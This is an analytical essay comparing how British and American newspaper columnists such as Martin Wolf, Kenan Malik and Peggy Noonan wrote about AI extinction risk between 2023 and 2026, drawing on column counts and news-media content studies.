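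Newport believed the danger of extinction was imaginary, but he still wanted to stop companies from behaving as though it were a risk worth taking. That position is less comfortable for the laboratories than ordinary scepticism. A company can tell a frightened public that it is working hard on safety, and it can tell a doubter that there is nothing to fear, but neither reply answers Newport's objection. He could support slowing down the laboratories without giving up anything he valued, since he thought the most useful AI, including systems that study proteins and drive cars, had little to do with the giant language models they were racing to build.

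## How British and American columnists compare in persistence and argument

The evidence is too patchy to conclude that American columnists were more persistent than British ones. Cal Newport, Peggy Noonan and Ezra Klein each wrote about AI more than once, but a reliable count would need every column each writer published between 2023 and 2026, and most of those are behind paywalls.

The table therefore gives minimums. It includes a column only if AI catastrophe is a main subject and the text and date survive in reprints, on other websites or on the writer's own site. A dash means that no such column was found, which is weak evidence that the writer ignored the subject. The Guardian's free archive probably holds more such columns by the paper's three writers.

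| Writer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source of the count and its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Wolf, FT | 1 | – | – | 3 | Reprints and copies; the September 2026 column has no byline but is almost certainly his |
| Kenan Malik, Observer | 2 | 1 | – | – | His own website, up to October 2025 |
| Jonathan Freedland, Guardian | 1 | – | – | – | One column, also in the Guardian Weekly |
| Emma Brockes, Guardian | – | – | – | 1 | One copy on QOSHE |
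| John Naughton, Observer | – | – | – | 1 | Openings on his blog, April 2026 only; the column is about hacking |
| Timothy Garton Ash, Guardian | – | – | – | 1 | His Substack; the newspaper version survives only in part |
| Ezra Klein, New York Times | 1 | – | – | – | One column; podcast episodes left out |
| Ross Douthat, New York Times | – | – | 1 | 1 | One newsletter and one column; another column is undated |
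| Thomas Friedman, New York Times | – | – | 1 | 1 | Two columns, one of them reprinted in Oman |
| Peggy Noonan, Wall Street Journal | 2 | – | – | 2 | Her own website |

Noonan clearly meets the definition of a recurring theme, with four columns in two calendar years. Malik meets it if his June 2023 column counts, but he split that column between the extinction statement and a wrongful arrest. Wolf also wrote enough columns, but he gave so much space to jobs and liability that a strict reader could exclude him.

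The definition measures how much attention a columnist paid to extinction, whether or not the columnist was alarmed by it. Malik qualifies for arguing three times that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about, and Wolf stopped short of writing that AI might kill everyone. None of the six British writers has three datable columns that treat extinction as a serious possibility.

Noonan, Malik and Wolf are also the three whose columns are easiest to find without a subscription, which probably helps explain why they seem so persistent. Noonan and Malik repost theirs, and other newspapers reprint Wolf's. Two equally persistent columnists can look very different if one's work is harder to find. When Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) tried to download 178,172 online articles about AI for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, paywalls and dead links left them with 17.5%. If a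 columnist has written five columns on AI catastrophe and each has a 17.5% chance of being readable, the chance of finding three or more is about 4%. For a columnist who reposts nine columns in ten, it is 99%.

Of the 20 columns in the table, seven are from 2023, ten from 2026 and only three from 2024 and 2025. This gap appears in both countries and fits the impression of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy that people stopped talking about the apocalypse. The Americans have two entries from 2025 and the British have none, but one of the two is the newsletter Douthat wrote after interviewing Daniel Kokotajlo.

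The lack of columns by Malik on AI catastrophe in 2025 is better evidence than the other gaps, because his website lists his columns week by week. From July to mid-October that year he published 15 in the Observer, and none was about AI catastrophe. Only one, *Knowledge Is More Than a Commodity* (Malik, 2025), touched on AI, and its subject was the value of knowledge.

He had also long been a sceptic. Malik (2018), in *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence*, was already responding to fears about AI, and the Observer's headline told readers to worry less about robots and more about "the techno panic". So his scepticism was not a reaction to the hype of 2023, and he still held it after six years in which AI improved enormously. His argument about power suggests that his scepticism may never have depended on how capable the technology was. But he may also have been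 slow to notice the improvement, since he repeatedly claimed that AGI was far away.

Guest essayists need separate treatment because they have no regular slot to return to. In the British papers, Ian Hogarth and Garrison Lovely each wrote one essay, and John Tasioulas and Nigel Shadbolt wrote one together. The number of essays is a poor measure of influence. Two months after Hogarth's essay, for example, the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce.

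### What the content analyses measure

Academic studies cover far more articles than this, though they mix news with opinion. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 by outlets in six countries. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and sort it into one of seven categories. The researchers also sorted 300 of the harms by hand, and the model's agreement with them scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. The final sample included 2,114 British articles and 7,983 American ones.

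| Share of articles mentioning the harm | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks, weapons and fraud | 38.0% | 31.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.8% | 37.4% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Failures and safety of AI systems | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% | 14.4% |
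| Overreliance and loss of human autonomy | 10.9% | 9.2% |

An article can fall into several categories, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%. The extinction argument belongs mostly under failures and safety, where the two countries differ by only 1.2 percentage points. Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small in samples of this size.

That category is also much wider than extinction, since it includes AI that is unreliable or hard to explain as well as AI that pursues its own goals. Among the American articles in this category, Allaham and colleagues found that left-leaning outlets complained about chatbots with crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about the end of humankind. Counting these articles together doesn't show who was worried about extinction.

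The gap in coverage of malicious use is too large to be due to chance. It suggests that British articles focused more on what people might do with AI, which is close to Malik's view that tools rarely cause harm by themselves. But the category also includes AI-designed weapons that could kill very many people, so the gap doesn't show that British journalists thought the danger was small.

The British sample is also lopsided. The Guardian supplied 38% of the articles, the Telegraph 14%, the Independent 11% and the Times 9%. These four titles, which do not include the FT, make up about 72% of the sample. The study also cannot show whether the British press is unusually interested in corporate power, because the second row of the table combines concentrated power with races between companies or states. Britain and the United States are again almost level in that row.

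A companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), does have a category for existential risk. It examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period and found threats to humanity's survival, or loss of control over AI, in 7.2% of them, with 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America. The European figure does not separate Britain from other countries, but the study used only articles in English, so British outlets probably supplied much of the European sample. If so, British papers may have mentioned the subject slightly more often than American ones, although a list of famous columnists suggests the opposite.

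This conclusion is tentative because GPT-4o put 155 of the 1,060 harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. That many errors could account for part of the 2.3-point gap between regions.

The same study found existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. If the pattern holds in Britain, the Telegraph and the Times may have published more about extinction than a reader without subscriptions would guess.

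*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* also compares newspapers, in Britain, the United States, China and India. According to a published summary, which gives no figures, hopes and fears differed between the four countries in line with what each stood to gain or lose from AI. In all four, stories in which technology itself brings salvation or ruin were more common than accounts of the social structures behind it. Malik's argument is about those social structures, so he may be less typical of the British press than his prominence on the open web suggests.

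Two further studies do not cover British newspapers. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the year before generative AI took off. The coverage was cautious and focused more on current uses than on speculative futures, so apocalyptic coverage was not a long-standing habit of the American press.

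The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that journalists at the New York Times and two papers from the Netherlands and Brazil often treated AI as inevitable between 2020 and September 2023. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, argued that this served big technology companies and that the papers should have given more space to people who wanted to resist. British columnists could be just as fatalistic. Wolf wrote in the FT in 2023 that the AI revolution would roll on.

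### Whom they fear and whom they believe

The next table compares the ten writers' arguments. It simplifies them, and several changed their minds.

| Writer | What is feared | Whose testimony is trusted | Who is blamed | What should be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Loss of control, lost jobs | A historian, Anthropic | Rival companies and states | Test models, agree a treaty with China, slow down |
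| Malik | Powerful people using AI to stay powerful | Experts who doubt AGI | Technology companies and their founders | More democratic scrutiny |
| Freedland | Extinction, lies, lost jobs | Frightened AI scientists | The race | Pause, and limit computing power |
| Brockes | Hostile AI, and people who misuse it | Investigative journalists | Sam Altman | Nothing specific |
| Naughton | Cyberattacks, public anger | Anthropic, on hacking | Technology bosses | Spread control among many institutions |
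| Garton Ash | A disaster that changes nothing | AI experts, a government institute | Profit and rivalry between states | Slow down, though he doubts anyone will |
| Klein | Loss of control | AI researchers | Competition, unprepared governments | Set standards for release |
| Douthat | Anything from upheaval to the end of the world | A former OpenAI researcher | Nobody in particular | Keep every possibility in mind |
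| Friedman | AI in the wrong hands | What he saw in China | Distrust between governments | Cooperation with China |
| Noonan | Loss of control, later a crippled power grid | Hinton, Dario Amodei | The people who make AI | A long pause in 2023, nothing by February 2026 |

Whether a columnist trusted AI insiders did not depend on nationality. The British columnists Freedland and Garton Ash and the Americans Klein and Noonan all relied on people who work or used to work in AI. Malik preferred experts who thought AGI was far away, and Ball, who wrote outside the five papers, argued that working in the industry makes people worse judges of it.

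The alarmed writers also relied on some of the same sources. Freedland, Garton Ash and Noonan all cited Geoffrey Hinton, so their columns, though published in three newspapers, did not give readers three independent reasons to worry. The same applies to Wolf, Naughton and Noonan, who all used Amodei's company as a source.

Naughton's remedy is the most unusual in the table. On his blog, Memex, he recommended an essay by Alex Chalmers, who argues that professional bodies, universities, malpractice insurers and procurement officers could govern AI in their own fields. Oncologists, for example, know more than a central regulator about using AI to treat cancer. Naughton didn't think this would break up the power of AI companies, but they would have to satisfy many authorities and couldn't just capture one regulator.

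This would work well for a product that needs customers, because a hospital can refuse to buy an unsafe diagnostic tool and an insurer can make it expensive to use. But a model that its makers are still testing has no buyer to refuse it. Chalmers left control of the most advanced models, the part of the problem that matters most for extinction, to governments.

### Corporate power, timelines and China

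The table gives some support to the common impression that British writers dwell on corporate power and the state, while Americans dwell on timelines and rivalry with China. Malik, Naughton and Brockes all made companies or their bosses central to their case. Friedman wrote mainly about China, and Douthat gave an hour to a forecaster who expected superintelligence within about two years. But the table covers only ten writers, and reclassifying one or two would erase the pattern.

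Both sides also have strong counter-examples. Noonan, a conservative at the Wall Street Journal, and Malik, a critic of inequality at the Observer, distrusted the makers of AI equally. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, another American columnist, Hiltzik (2026), wrote in October of systems that only "seemed to have developed minds of their own". The headline's advice was to worry about the humans behind them. Hiltzik pointed out that Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic after only a few months, which is a fair reason not to treat him as a veteran of the company.

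According to its summary, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the American magazine Current Affairs, asks why "ruthless private companies" have so much power over the human future, whether or not AI causes extinction. The argument is much like one that might appear in an Observer column. Klein, too, interviewed government advisers about how little the state had planned for.

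Among the British writers, Wolf wanted an AI disarmament treaty between the US and China, Hogarth spent part of his essay on whether China could catch up, and Garton Ash repeated a Californian timeline of a couple of years. They had at least as much reason as the Americans to care about China, because a race between the two countries would endanger Britain whoever won.

Political leaning may explain more than nationality. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning British outlets stressed economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. They add that headlines about ChatGPT a few years later showed no such strong divide. Malik and Friedman could differ partly because Malik is a left-wing critic of capitalism and Friedman writes about foreign affairs. They would probably have disagreed in the same way if both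 had lived in London.

Malik and Ball both suggested, as British sceptics often do, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that stories of existential risk do not distract people from immediate harms. This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to readers. Newspapers and governments may behave differently, because front-page space and ministers' time are limited, but sceptics would need separate evidence that talk of extinction had crowded out other issues there.

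### Why the records differ

Paywalls are the best-supported explanation for the differences between the British and American records, although they are not evidence of what the columnists wrote. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal also charge readers, but copies of some columns are available outside the paywall, as Noonan's are and most of William Hague's in the Times were not. Someone with subscriptions to all the papers could settle the question in a few days by counting each writer's AI columns as a share of everything they published.

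Distance from the AI laboratories is a more appealing explanation for the difference between British and American columnists, but there is less evidence for it. Garton Ash wrote his column after a summer in California, and Klein was alarmed partly by his own conversations with researchers. But British columnists could meet such researchers without leaving the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, the dinner party that alarmed Hogarth took place there, and James W. Phillips talked to frightened researchers while working in Downing Street.

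Access to researchers may not cause columnists' alarm. A columnist who is already worried has more reason to seek out researchers, and Newport, a computer scientist himself, remained a sceptic. The causal claim would be more convincing if several columnists without strong opinions had visited a laboratory and come back frightened. Garton Ash comes closest, but he is one case, so the claim remains mostly conjecture.

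Another possibility is that American papers gave the subject to technology specialists while British ones left it to general columnists. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar split in journalism as a whole. It argues that business and technology journalists followed the rise and fall of the hype while many people who should have been paying serious attention were not, and that "incurious scepticism" was not an adequate response.

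Specialists tend to follow the industry's mood. *The New Politics of the AI Apocalypse* (2026), an American technology column available on QOSHE, recounts that at the end of 2025 insiders were doubtful and executives were discussing a bubble, until better coding models revived the excitement within weeks. But this doesn't explain the national difference. Noonan, Klein, Douthat and Friedman are all general columnists, and Britain's two technology specialists, Naughton and John Thornhill, have each written only one datable column on AI catastrophe. In this small sample, specialising in technology did not make anyone more persistent.

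Podcasts are a better-supported explanation. An interviewee told Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, that existential risk from AI is a "big and kind of crazy-sounding topic" and very hard to convey in an 800-word column. Klein's record fits this well. He has only one datable column on the danger, but he returned to it on his podcast in 2023 and 2025. If episodes counted as columns, the danger would meet the definition of a recurring theme in his work.

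The podcast format may explain why Klein kept returning to the subject, but it doesn't explain why British columnists did so less often. Britain has plenty of podcasts, and the Observer's new owner was known for them. British writers may have discussed extinction at length on air, which a search of newspaper columns would miss. It is unknown whether they did, so any estimate of how much this affects the comparison is a guess.

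The pull of domestic politics is clearest in Malik's columns from the summer of 2025. He filed six of the 15 under race and immigration. In September, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his four columns covered subjects more pressing to readers than a machine that did not yet exist: national flags, the murder of the American activist Charlie Kirk, Tommy Robinson's far-right rally in London and the changing meaning of antisemitism.

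Voters gave columnists little reason to write about AI either. Robbins wrote in September 2026 that the subject had never featured in the Ipsos Issues Index, a survey in which people in Britain say what worries them without being given a list. People respond much more strongly when a survey mentions the dangers of AI. Robbins concluded that the alarm among politicians came from wealthy American lobbyists, citing the American funding of ControlAI, whose campaign had persuaded MPs, peers and the Bishop of Hereford to write to the prime minister.

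The survey shows that AI was not at the front of people's minds, but it doesn't show that they were calm about it. Someone who can't pay the rent may name the cost of living and still be frightened of superintelligence. It is also not obvious that American columnists had fewer distractions, since Noonan's column before the midterm elections mentioned AI only in passing. Domestic politics is therefore a good explanation of why columnists in both countries wrote less about extinction after 2023, but a poor explanation of any difference between them.
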